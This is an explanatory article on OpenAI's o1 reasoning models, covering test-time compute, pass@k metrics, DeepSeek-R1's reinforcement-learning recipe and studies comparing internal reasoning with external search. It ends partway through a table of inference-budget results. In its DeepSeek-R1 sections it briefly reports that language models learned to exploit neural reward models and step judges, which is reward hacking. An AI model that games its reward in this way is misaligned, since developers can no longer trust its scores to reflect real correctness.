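# OpenAI's o1 models: reasoning at inference and what external search adds

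## What o1 is and what test-time compute means

o1 is a large language model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released a preview of it on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, meaning a language model whose training leads it to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Earlier chatbots usually began their answer straight away. o1 first worked through the problem in text that the user mostly did not see, which made it slower and more expensive but better at mathematics, programming and science.

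With o1, users could buy more computation for a single answer. That computation can go into longer reasoning inside the model or into methods outside it, such as asking the same question many times and taking a vote, running the programs the model writes, or searching over plans. Each approach helps when used alone on a suitable task, but it is much less clear how much the external methods add when the model already reasons at length.

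### Tokens, chains of thought and reinforcement learning

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is typically a word or part of one. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Because the choice of token normally involves chance, the same question can produce a different answer each time. Methods that ask a model the same question repeatedly depend on this variation.

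Each token also takes a fairly predictable amount of arithmetic. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) approximated it as two operations per parameter (the numbers adjusted in training), plus a term that grows with the length of the text so far. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 16 billion operations per token, or about 16 trillion for a thousand-token answer. The number of tokens is therefore a reasonable first measure of how much computation an answer took, at least when comparing answers from the same model.

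Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while it answers a question, whereas train-time compute is the computation its developers used to make it. For years developers put most of their effort into training bigger models on more data, and users typically gave the finished model one attempt at each problem.

Chain-of-thought prompting was an early way to improve that one attempt. The user asks the model to write out its steps before the answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. These steps make the output longer, but the model computes each new token from all the text before it, so it can use the 340 and the 68 when it produces the final 408.

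With o1, OpenAI used training instead of prompting to instill this habit. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, summed up the change on release day as "trained for chain of thought". OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a procedure scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. This requires a way to score attempts, but nobody has to write out the ideal solution in advance. According to the system card published with the full model (OpenAI, 2024), the o1 models learn through this training to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

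### Two ways to spend more on one question

Internal reasoning uses test-time compute to produce a longer chain of thought within a single model response. OpenAI calls the units of that chain reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. Users cannot read these tokens through the API (the interface other programs use to call the model) but pay the same rate for them as for ordinary output. In the worked example in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer come to about 3,300 billed output tokens. At the $10 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for its GPT-6.1 Sol model when it came out in September 2026, such a response costs 3.3 cents,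 including 3 cents for the reasoning tokens.

Users can partly control the length of the chain through a setting called reasoning effort. On current OpenAI models, it can range from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every value. The setting guides the amount of reasoning but doesn't fix it, and the models still tend to use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. The question, reasoning and answer must all fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. If the chain reaches that limit, or a lower one set by the user, the response stops, possibly before any visible answer has appeared, and the user still pays. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens to begin with.

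External search is any procedure outside the model that calls it several times and combines, checks or redirects the results. The simplest form is repeated sampling, which means asking the same model the same question many times independently. Sixty-four copies of the response above would cost about $2.11 in output, but they can all run at the same moment, so the user need not wait much longer than for one. Their combined length also isn't limited by the context window. But no attempt can use the results of another. If the ninth attempt runs into a dead end, the tenth may run into the same one, whereas in a single long chain the model can in principle detect the dead end and turn back.

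This is the difference between serial compute, which lengthens one attempt, and parallel compute, which runs several independent attempts. Serial compute can also be part of an external search. For example, a script might run a program that the model has written, detect a crash, and send the error message back with a request for a repair. This is external search because the script controls what happens next, and it is serial because each call builds on the last.

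In commercial products, too, it can be hard to distinguish reasoning inside the model from search outside it. OpenAI sells a "pro" mode for some of its models, separate from the effort setting, which it describes as performing "more model work" before the final answer. That could equally mean one longer chain of thought or several attempts that OpenAI's servers merge before replying, so a customer who makes one call and gets one answer may already be paying for something like a search.

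Stacking means applying external search to a model that already reasons at length internally. When a model answers immediately, external search may provide the only check or second attempt. A reasoning model may have already tried alternatives and corrected mistakes in its own chain of thought, so external search may partly repeat that work.

### From o1-preview to o3

OpenAI released two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. In its product announcement, OpenAI (2024) described o1-preview as an early version that lacked many of the features that made ChatGPT useful, such as web browsing, and said that its existing model GPT-4o would be more capable for many common cases in the near term. o1-mini was smaller, faster and 80% cheaper than o1-preview, and OpenAI aimed it at coding and other work that needs reasoning more than broad world knowledge. At first, paying ChatGPT users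 could send 30 messages a week to o1-preview and 50 to o1-mini.

The full o1 followed on 5 December 2024, first for subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Team plans (VentureBeat, 2024). OpenAI introduced a $200-a-month Pro plan the same day. Developers got o1 on 17 December, now with the reasoning-effort setting, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. On 19 March 2025, OpenAI added o1-pro to the API, a more expensive version that used more compute per answer.

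OpenAI's September 2024 announcements included test results for the full o1, which was still in development, but outside developers could call only o1-preview and o1-mini through the API until mid-December. A study from the autumn of 2024 that reports on "o1" may well have used one of those two models, which have different strengths.

OpenAI named o1's successor o3, skipping "o2" to avoid a trademark conflict with the mobile carrier O2. It released a small version, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025, then o3 itself and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. The new models replaced o1 in ChatGPT that day for Plus, Pro and Team users, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Releases Smarter AI Models* (2025). In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which also reasons, and dropped the separate "o" names for its later flagship models. OpenAI has scheduled o3's removal from the API for 11 December 2026.

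OpenAI no longer serves o1, which it switched off in the API on 23 October 2026 (Batista, 2026, *Fim de uma era*). OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, and the company now recommends the newer GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work. Users cannot set reasoning to "none" on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Measuring success over several attempts

When a model gets one attempt per problem, the obvious measure is the share of problems it solves. With several attempts, there are at least two things to measure. Brown and colleagues use "coverage" for whether any attempt produced a correct answer, and "precision" for whether the system then submitted it. Published scores sometimes measure only coverage.

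The usual measure of coverage is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Take one problem that the model solves with probability p on each try. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2, pass@1 is 20%, pass@5 is 67% and pass@20 is about 99%.

The formula holds for one problem at a time. For a benchmark, one computes pass@k for each problem and then averages the results. It is a mistake to put the average p into the formula instead. If a benchmark has two problems, and the model always solves one and never solves the other, the average p is 0.5 and the formula gives 75% for two attempts. The true figure is 50%, however many attempts the model makes.

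In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate. They draw n samples for a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Brown and colleagues use this estimator and credit it to earlier work by Chen and colleagues. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Say a model makes five attempts and gets one right, and we want pass@2. There are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs, and C(4, 2) = 6 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 6/10 = 40%. Putting the observed success rate of 1/5 into the first formula gives 36%, because that calculation in effect lets a pair contain the same attempt twice. Over many repetitions the shortcut comes out too low on average, while the estimator comes out right on average,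 which is what statisticians mean by "unbiased".

Neither formula includes the step of choosing an answer. pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is correct. If no one can recognise the right answer, a high score can mean very little. For example, a program that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions with four options has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%.

A real system needs a selection rule, a procedure that picks one answer from the candidates. Majority vote, which some papers write as cons@k (for "consensus"), submits the answer that occurs most often among k samples. It needs no judge, but it requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers; two correct programs rarely match line for line. It also fails when the most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, pass@10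 is above 99%, but a vote over a large number of samples will almost always pick the wrong answer.

In best-of-n, the system scores n candidate answers and submits the one with the highest score. The score often comes from a verifier, a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct. The proof checker Lean, for example, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they can miss errors on other inputs. For a mathematics problem in ordinary prose, there may be no such tool, so researchers tend to use a reward model, a second neural network that is trained to score answers and can be wrong.

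Brown and colleagues measured how much can depend on choosing the right answer from many samples. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, open, non-reasoning model, on 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, which is all but two of the problems. When majority voting or a reward model had to choose the answer, the best improvement over the same range was only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap between coverage and accuracy can largely close for code with good tests or proofs in Lean, because the checker picks out the correct candidate.

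A reasoning model's score should be reported with its metric. In its September 2024 product announcement, OpenAI wrote that its new reasoning model had scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, but didn't say how many attempts that took. OpenAI's technical post from the same day, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that the 83% came from a vote among 64 samples per problem, and that the model averaged 74% with one sample.

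## How o1 reasons before it answers

OpenAI has not fully explained how it built o1. The technical post that reports the 74% describes the training in general terms, reproduces several chains of thought, and gives one chart about compute and a table of test scores. It leaves out the learning algorithm, the source of the rewards, the training problems and the size of the model. Outsiders proposed hypotheses about the missing details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model of similar ability, and described its training in detail, which provides indirect evidence for judging some of those hypotheses.

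### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI says a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. The model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and change its approach when stuck.

In some of the reasoning chains OpenAI has published, o1 questions its own work. Rush and Ritter give several examples in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling* (2024). In one, the model starts on some algebra and breaks off with "Wait, actually, this may not help us directly". In another, it considers a possible answer and then writes "Is that a good explanation? Hmm." Because OpenAI chose which chains to publish, they don't show how often o1 catches its own mistakes.

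The model learned to produce these chains through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, not by copying chains that people wrote. Rush and Ritter quote an OpenAI researcher who said that training on humans' written thought processes was the obvious idea, but that reinforcement learning on the model's own chains did even better. This method is also easier to scale up, since a model can keep producing new attempts as long as there is computing power to run it.

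### Reading the compute chart

OpenAI's chart has two panels showing o1's pass@1 accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), an exam for strong high-school students on which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The left panel plots accuracy against train-time compute, and the right panel plots it against test-time compute. In both, accuracy rises along a roughly straight line.

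The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means that

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of percentage points gained each time compute grows tenfold. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), read the values off the chart. Both panels span a factor of about 100. Over that range, more test-time compute takes accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, so b is about 30 points, or 9 points per doubling. If it cost one cent per problem to reach 20%, it would cost ten cents to reach 50% and a dollar to reach 80%.

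The training line is about half as steep. A hundredfold increase in training compute raises accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would require about 10,000 times as much compute. Ord checked this against a later OpenAI chart that covers the training of both o1 and o3. In that chart, a 10,000-fold increase raised accuracy on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%.

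Training can still be good value, because a developer pays for it once but pays for test-time compute on every question. Ord also points out that reinforcement learning at first added perhaps 1% to the cost of training the underlying model, so the first large scale-ups were cheap. Further scale-ups are no longer cheap once reinforcement learning costs as much as the original training.

Neither horizontal axis has numbers. A later version of the chart added relative values, which confirm the factor of 100, but no absolute ones, so readers can't work out how many tokens or dollars per problem it took to reach 80%. The chart also doesn't show how OpenAI varied test-time compute, for example by cutting chains off at different lengths or by changing a setting like reasoning effort. Nor does it show how much test-time compute OpenAI allowed while measuring the training curve.

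It is unclear what "train-time compute" includes. The research group Epoch AI examined the chart that covers o3 and concluded that the axis probably counts only the reasoning training. The earliest version of o1 on that chart has about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scores around 25% on AIME. That would be very surprising if the axis included the original training on text, because the early model would then have had hardly any. The axis on the o1 chart probably also counts only the reasoning training. If so, the left panel shows what reinforcement learning adds to a language model that already took a lot of compute to train.

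A straight line is also weaker evidence of good reasoning than it looks. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord compared the o1 chart with Brown and colleagues' results from repeatedly sampling ordinary models, whose curves also look fairly straight between about 20% and 80%. He guessed that o1 does better than this brute-force method, but found little in the published data to show it. A chart of o1 and repeated sampling over the same range of compute would show whether he was right, but OpenAI didn't provide one.

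The comparison favors o1 in one respect, because Brown and colleagues' curves mostly show coverage (the share of problems that at least one sample solves), while OpenAI's chart shows pass@1, which counts only the answer o1 submits. If each point comes from single responses, o1 used the extra tokens to produce better final answers without anyone checking the candidates.

### Scores with one attempt

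OpenAI tested o1 at its highest compute setting unless it stated otherwise, so o1's scores belong near the high-compute end of the right-hand panel. All the percentages below are pass@1.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

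GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MMLU is also multiple-choice and covers 57 subjects, many of which depend mostly on knowledge. Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and gives competitors chess-style ratings. OpenAI simulated these contests with up to ten submissions per problem, so the Codeforces row doesn't strictly measure single attempts.

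o1's gains over GPT-4o vary widely. On AIME, where one slip in a long calculation makes the answer wrong, o1 scored eight times as high as GPT-4o. On MMLU it gained less than three points and scored slightly below o1-preview. Among the sciences, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics (92.8% against 59.5%) but by fewer than 8 in biology (69.2% against 61.6%).

OpenAI also had human trainers compare anonymized answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended prompts. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't suited to every use. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that only some problems benefit from longer thinking. That might fully explain the uneven results, but the training could also have favored subjects in which a computer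 can check the answer.

The extra reasoning takes time. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, needed 70 hours to put 400 tasks through o1, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o.

### Hypotheses about the method

Early discussions of o1 often confused how the model answers a question with how OpenAI trained it. The two can differ, since a developer could use tree search to find good solutions during training and then sell a model that writes a single chain of reasoning from beginning to end.

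Most of the evidence suggests that o1 uses one long chain of thought when it answers. At a question-and-answer session for developers, an OpenAI representative said that o1 was a "model" and "not a system". *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, which Nathan Lambert wrote for Interconnects soon after the release, reports this remark but cautions that it may be incomplete. Nat McAleese of OpenAI later described the o-series as "just" language models trained with reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. OpenAI's score table also lists a vote among 64 samples separately from pass@1, which suggests that a single response doesn't include such a vote. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, though, and users can't inspect the raw chain to confirm it.

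The training is harder to pin down. Rush and Ritter set out the problem in a general form. Let x be the question, z a chain of thought and y the answer. The probability that the model gives answer y is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every chain the model might write. Training should raise the total probability of answers that pass a check. No one can go through all possible chains, so a developer needs some way to find useful ones. Rush and Ritter considered four.

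Guess and check is the simplest approach. The developer samples many chains for each problem, trains the model on those that end in a correct answer, and repeats the cycle. This had worked well in earlier research and is easy to scale up. But Rush and Ritter saw no evidence that it teaches a model to plan or to correct itself, and it wastes a lot of computation on failed attempts.

With process rewards, a second model scores each step of a chain of thought. To produce training data for that model, a developer can have the language model finish a partial solution many times and count how often the final answer is right. If 7 of 10 completions succeed after step three but only 2 of 10 after step four, step four probably contains a mistake. In earlier studies, verifiers that judged steps did better than verifiers that judged only final answers. Rush and Ritter also noted that a model could learn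 to do this checking inside its own chain, which would explain remarks like "Is that a good explanation?". They weren't sure that step scores would be enough to teach planning.

Tree search is the most elaborate proposal. Its model is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. The program treats each partial solution as a position in a game. It follows a promising path, samples about five possible next steps, picks one, completes the solution from there and records whether the answer was right. In the version Rush and Ritter describe, the choice of path depends on

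w/N + α × √(ln N_parent / N)

where N is the number of visits to a step, w the number of those visits that led to a correct answer, N_parent the number of visits to the step before it, and α a constant. The first term favors steps that have worked so far, and the second favors steps that the search has rarely tried. The developer then trains the model on what the search finds. AlphaZero's success counted in favor of this idea. Against it were the cost of keeping many partial solutions open, the complexity of the algorithm, and comments and rumors from OpenAI that pointed elsewhere.

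In the fourth proposal, learning to correct, the developer takes a failed chain, finds a continuation that repairs it, and trains the model on the failure and the repair together. The developer can also write out an entire tree search, including dead ends, as a single text and train on that. This kind of training would directly explain why o1's chains backtrack. However, the model may learn to ignore the bad beginning, or the mistakes in the examples may differ from the ones it makes itself. There was also little experimental evidence for the proposal at the time.

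Lambert's view shifted. In his first post, he wrote that OpenAI had definitely used some "search" algorithm based on reinforcement learning. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he considered a simpler possibility, that the developer rewards only the final result, with no scores for intermediate steps and no search tree. A model trained this way could come to write chains that try something, reject it and try something else, which looks a lot like search, just because such chains end in correct answers more often.

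### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this simpler possibility directly in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict text but had not yet had the usual training on example conversations. They told it to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

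A simple program computed the reward. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with the known one, and for code, it ran the submission against test cases. It also rewarded using the tags correctly, with the same weight. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sensible or included self-correction. Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had seen language models learn to exploit them during long training runs, a problem known as reward hacking.

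The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares attempts at the same question. The model makes 16 attempts, and attempt i with reward r_i receives the score

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation cover all 16 rewards. Suppose that four attempts are correct and earn 1 while the other twelve earn 0, leaving the tag reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the correct chains more probable and the wrong ones less so. It limits the size of each change and adds a small penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

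Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so if a chain contains an error and then a successful repair, both become more probable. Over many examples, though, habits that tend to lead to correct answers should become more common relative to those that don't. If all 16 attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from it because the rewards don't differ. The training problems therefore have to be ones that the current model solves sometimes but not always.

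Each training step used 32 questions with about 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single sample per question. The responses grew longer throughout training and included more checking and more alternative approaches. At one stage, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. Guo and colleagues initially limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens. When they doubled the limit at step 8,200, both accuracy and response length jumped.

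So rewards for correct final answers were enough to produce the habits OpenAI had described, in a model that writes a single chain of thought. OpenAI may have trained o1 differently, but o1's behavior is no longer evidence of a more complicated method, such as a hidden tree search or a collection of hand-made corrections.

Much of the benefit of reasoning seems to depend on longer chains of thought. Ord compared two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7, which was probably built from Sonnet 3.6. With chains of equal length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. But it could make good use of chains about 30 times as long, and those accounted for most of its advantage.

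R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese within one chain and was often hard to read. On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, it scored only 46.6%. To make the finished R1, Guo and colleagues went through several more stages:

- They trained the base model on a few thousand readable chains, most of which began as R1-Zero outputs that other models and human annotators cleaned up.
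- They ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
- They sampled many solutions from the resulting model, kept the correct and readable ones, and trained on about 600,000 of these together with 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation.
- They finished with a further round of reinforcement learning, which also used reward models for helpfulness and safety.

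The third stage is essentially guess and check, so the hypotheses are compatible. AIME accuracy fell to 59.0% after the first stage, recovered to 74.0% after the second, and ended at 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero. The IFEval score rose to 83.3%. Reinforcement learning alone had already given the model nearly all of its ability on AIME, and the later stages mostly made the model more usable.

R1 also came close to o1. Guo and colleagues report that o1 scored 79.2% on AIME 2024. On a 2025 AIME exam, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%.

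DeepSeek tried and abandoned two of the more elaborate methods, step-level rewards and tree search. For step-level rewards, the team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a given step was correct. Labels produced by models were unreliable, and human labels were too expensive at that scale. Using a trained model to judge steps also encouraged reward hacking. For tree search, the team had the model mark its steps with tags, searched for answers using a second model that estimated how promising each partial solution was, and trained both models on the results. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and when the team capped the number of branches, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second model was also difficult to train well, and without good estimates, repeating the search and training didn't improve the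 models.

Guo and colleagues describe these failed attempts briefly, without detailed results, and say the failures don't show that the methods can't work. The attempts also concerned training. They accept that step-level scores can help rank finished answers, and that tree search can improve results at the answering stage when a good value model already exists.

The simple recipe needs a reliable way to check answers, so DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data and used only a short period of reinforcement learning for tasks like writing. The recipe also seems to need a capable starting model. In early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters showed no real improvement on AIME, as their responses grew longer but became repetitive. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. However, a 32-billion-parameter model reached only 47.0% on AIME 2024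 through its own reinforcement learning, compared with 72.6% for a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs.

There is also some doubt about where R1's habits came from. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in the base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, although they say they didn't add any on purpose. If some of those answers came from o1, the base model might already have seen the kind of reasoning it later seemed to discover. To test this, the team repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1 was released. The retrained model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. That is far below R1, but it can't be the result of copying o1. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of the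 AI company Hugging Face said he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI's outputs, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work made it fairly clear that reinforcement learning alone could give very high performance.

### Could search on GPT-4o have done the same?

If o1's advantage comes from trying alternatives and correcting mistakes, a script that makes an ordinary model do the same might achieve something similar. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a few weeks after o1's release. In the paper, "o1" refers to o1-preview and o1-mini.

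Wu and colleagues used four benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and Collie asks for text that obeys strict rules, such as a paragraph of exactly three sentences without certain words. They removed the easier questions from both by discarding those that more than two of a group of other models could answer. The other two benchmarks are 139 problems from the lowest division of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) and 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024.

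Wu and colleagues ran four kinds of external search on top of GPT-4o. In best-of-n, GPT-4o wrote 4 or 8 answers and then picked one itself. In step-wise best-of-n, it split the problem into parts and chose among candidates for each part before moving on. In Self-Refine, it criticized and rewrote its own answer. The agent workflow broke a task into planned stages and used tools and prompts written for that type of task. For programming and mathematics, they used two ready-made assistants from OpenAI's collection of customized ChatGPT versions.

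| Method | HotpotQA | Collie | USACO | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 13.1% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 12.2% |
| Best-of-4 | 13.5% | 39.8% | 5.0% | 12.2% |
| Best-of-8 | 16.4% | 38.5% | 7.9% | 13.3% |
| Step-wise, 1 candidate | 13.5% | 5.3% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Step-wise, 4 candidates | 15.7% | 19.6% | 0% | 7.8% |
| Self-Refine | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Agent workflow | 15.0% | 46.1% | 22.2% | 15.6% |
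| o1-preview | 14.6% | 34.1% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| o1-mini | 15.3% | 53.5% | 12.2% | 62.0% |

The o1 models solved 44% and 62% of the AIME problems. Best-of-8 solved only one more of the 90 problems than a single answer from GPT-4o, and even the agent workflow solved less than 16%. On the programming problems, o1-preview solved twice the share that the agent workflow did, but the workflow beat o1-mini. The o1 models had no real advantage on HotpotQA, where best-of-8 scored slightly higher, and o1-preview did worse than plain GPT-4o on Collie.

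Some of the low scores probably reflect how Wu and colleagues set up the methods. The step-wise procedure with one candidate involves no selection, yet it did much worse than a direct answer on three of the four benchmarks. So splitting up the task must have lowered the scores, and adding candidates recovered only part of the loss. Wu and colleagues suggest that the many intermediate steps led the model away from the original instructions. They give a similar reason for Self-Refine's poor result on Collie, where each revision may have introduced small departures from the required format. A score of exactly zero on two benchmarks looks more like a formatting failure than a loss of ability.

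The judge also limited accuracy. Wu and colleagues repeated best-of-4 on HotpotQA with two specialized reward models and with humans choosing the answer. Accuracy stayed below 15% with GPT-4o or either reward model as the judge, but reached 33% with humans, more than twice the score of either o1 model. GPT-4o had therefore produced many correct answers that the automatic judges failed to pick. The 33% is best read as an upper limit, because judges who knew the right answer would in effect be measuring how often at least one of the four answers was correct.

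Wu and colleagues also sorted o1's reasoning into six patterns, using 20 to 30 samples per benchmark. Breaking a problem into parts was among the most common, and on mathematics and programming problems o1 often reused a well-known method. But the examples in their paper look like the short summaries that ChatGPT displays in place of the raw chain of thought, so the patterns may partly reflect how OpenAI's software summarizes the reasoning.

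The comparison didn't control for token use, and a few GPT-4o answers can use far fewer tokens than one long chain, so part of o1's lead might come from using more tokens. Guo and colleagues examined this using DeepSeek-R1 and 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8% with one response each, using 8,793 reasoning tokens on average. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Voting among 16 GPT-4o answers hardly improved its score, even though it would use about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 did.

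GPT-4o and R1 differ in more than reasoning training, so DeepSeek-V3 is a fairer comparison. It comes from the same base model as R1 but received conventional training afterwards. It scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, about half of R1's 79.8%. On MMLU the two were only about two points apart, at 88.5% and 90.8%. In competition mathematics, most of the difference therefore seems to come from reasoning training, and 16 votes are a poor substitute for it.

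## Longer thinking or more attempts: dividing a token budget

Someone with a reasoning model and a million tokens to spend on a problem can put them all into one long attempt or split them among, say, ten attempts of 100,000 tokens each. Let p(b) be the chance that a single attempt with b tokens succeeds. If k independent attempts share a total budget B equally, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

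pass@k = 1 − (1 − p(B/k))^k

This is the earlier coverage formula, except that the chance of success now depends on each attempt's share of the budget. Suppose one attempt with the full million tokens succeeds 60% of the time. Ten attempts of 100,000 tokens do better only if each succeeds more than 8.8% of the time. At 15% each, pass@10 is 80%, but at 5% it is only 40%. If the problem can't be solved in 100,000 tokens, pass@10 is zero. So pass@10 with short attempts can fall below pass@1 with the full budget, which can't happen when every attempt gets the full budget. Pass@10 also overstates how well short attempts work in practice, because someone would still have to pick out the correct answer among the ten.

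### Controlling the length of a chain

Effort settings and token caps give users of commercial models only rough control over the length of a reasoning chain. Budget forcing, which works on an open model, gives tighter control. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open non-reasoning model, for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with reasoning chains written by a Google model. The resulting model, s1-32B, writes a special marker when it has finished thinking and then gives its answer. To shorten a chain, the software inserts the marker early, followed by "Final Answer:", which makes the model give its best answer so far. To lengthen a chain, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, s1-32B counted two r's in "raspberry" and began to end its reasoning. After the software added "Wait", the model reread the word and corrected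 the count to three.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, s1-32B scored 50.0% (15 problems) without added thinking, 53.3% (16) when the software blocked the marker twice, and 56.7% (17) at best. Accuracy levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried to control length through the prompt. When they stated a token limit, the model kept to it in only two of five test runs, because it couldn't reliably count tokens. When they limited the number of steps, it wrote a few long steps or many short ones and used about the same total number of tokens. A general instruction to think for a short or a long time changed both length and accuracy, and is the most similar of these methods to an effort setting. Budget forcing requires access to the chain of thought while the model is writing it, so o1 users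 could never use it.

### The AI Security Institute's study

s1-32B's chains ran to several thousand tokens. For budgets in the millions, the broadest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6. They also reused the institute's results from two cybersecurity tests, one with ten models and the other with five. That made twelve models in all, from o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026).

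On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it got only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it got "oracle" feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct one. A separate model also stopped an attempt after three equivalent answers in a row.

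McFadyen and colleagues set reasoning effort to "high" or "xhigh" and allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Whenever the accumulated text passed 130,000 tokens, the model's summary replaced the earlier part, so an attempt could continue well beyond the context window. The budgets count everything the model reads as well as what it writes, so a 10-million-token attempt contains much less than 10 million tokens of new reasoning.

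| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Cap in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | +11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3M | 10M | +1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | +11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16M | 30M | +0.3 | 1.0 |
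| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | +0.3 | 0.1 |
| Capture-the-flag (hacking exercises) | 71 | – | 50M | – | – |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1 | – | 100M | – | – |

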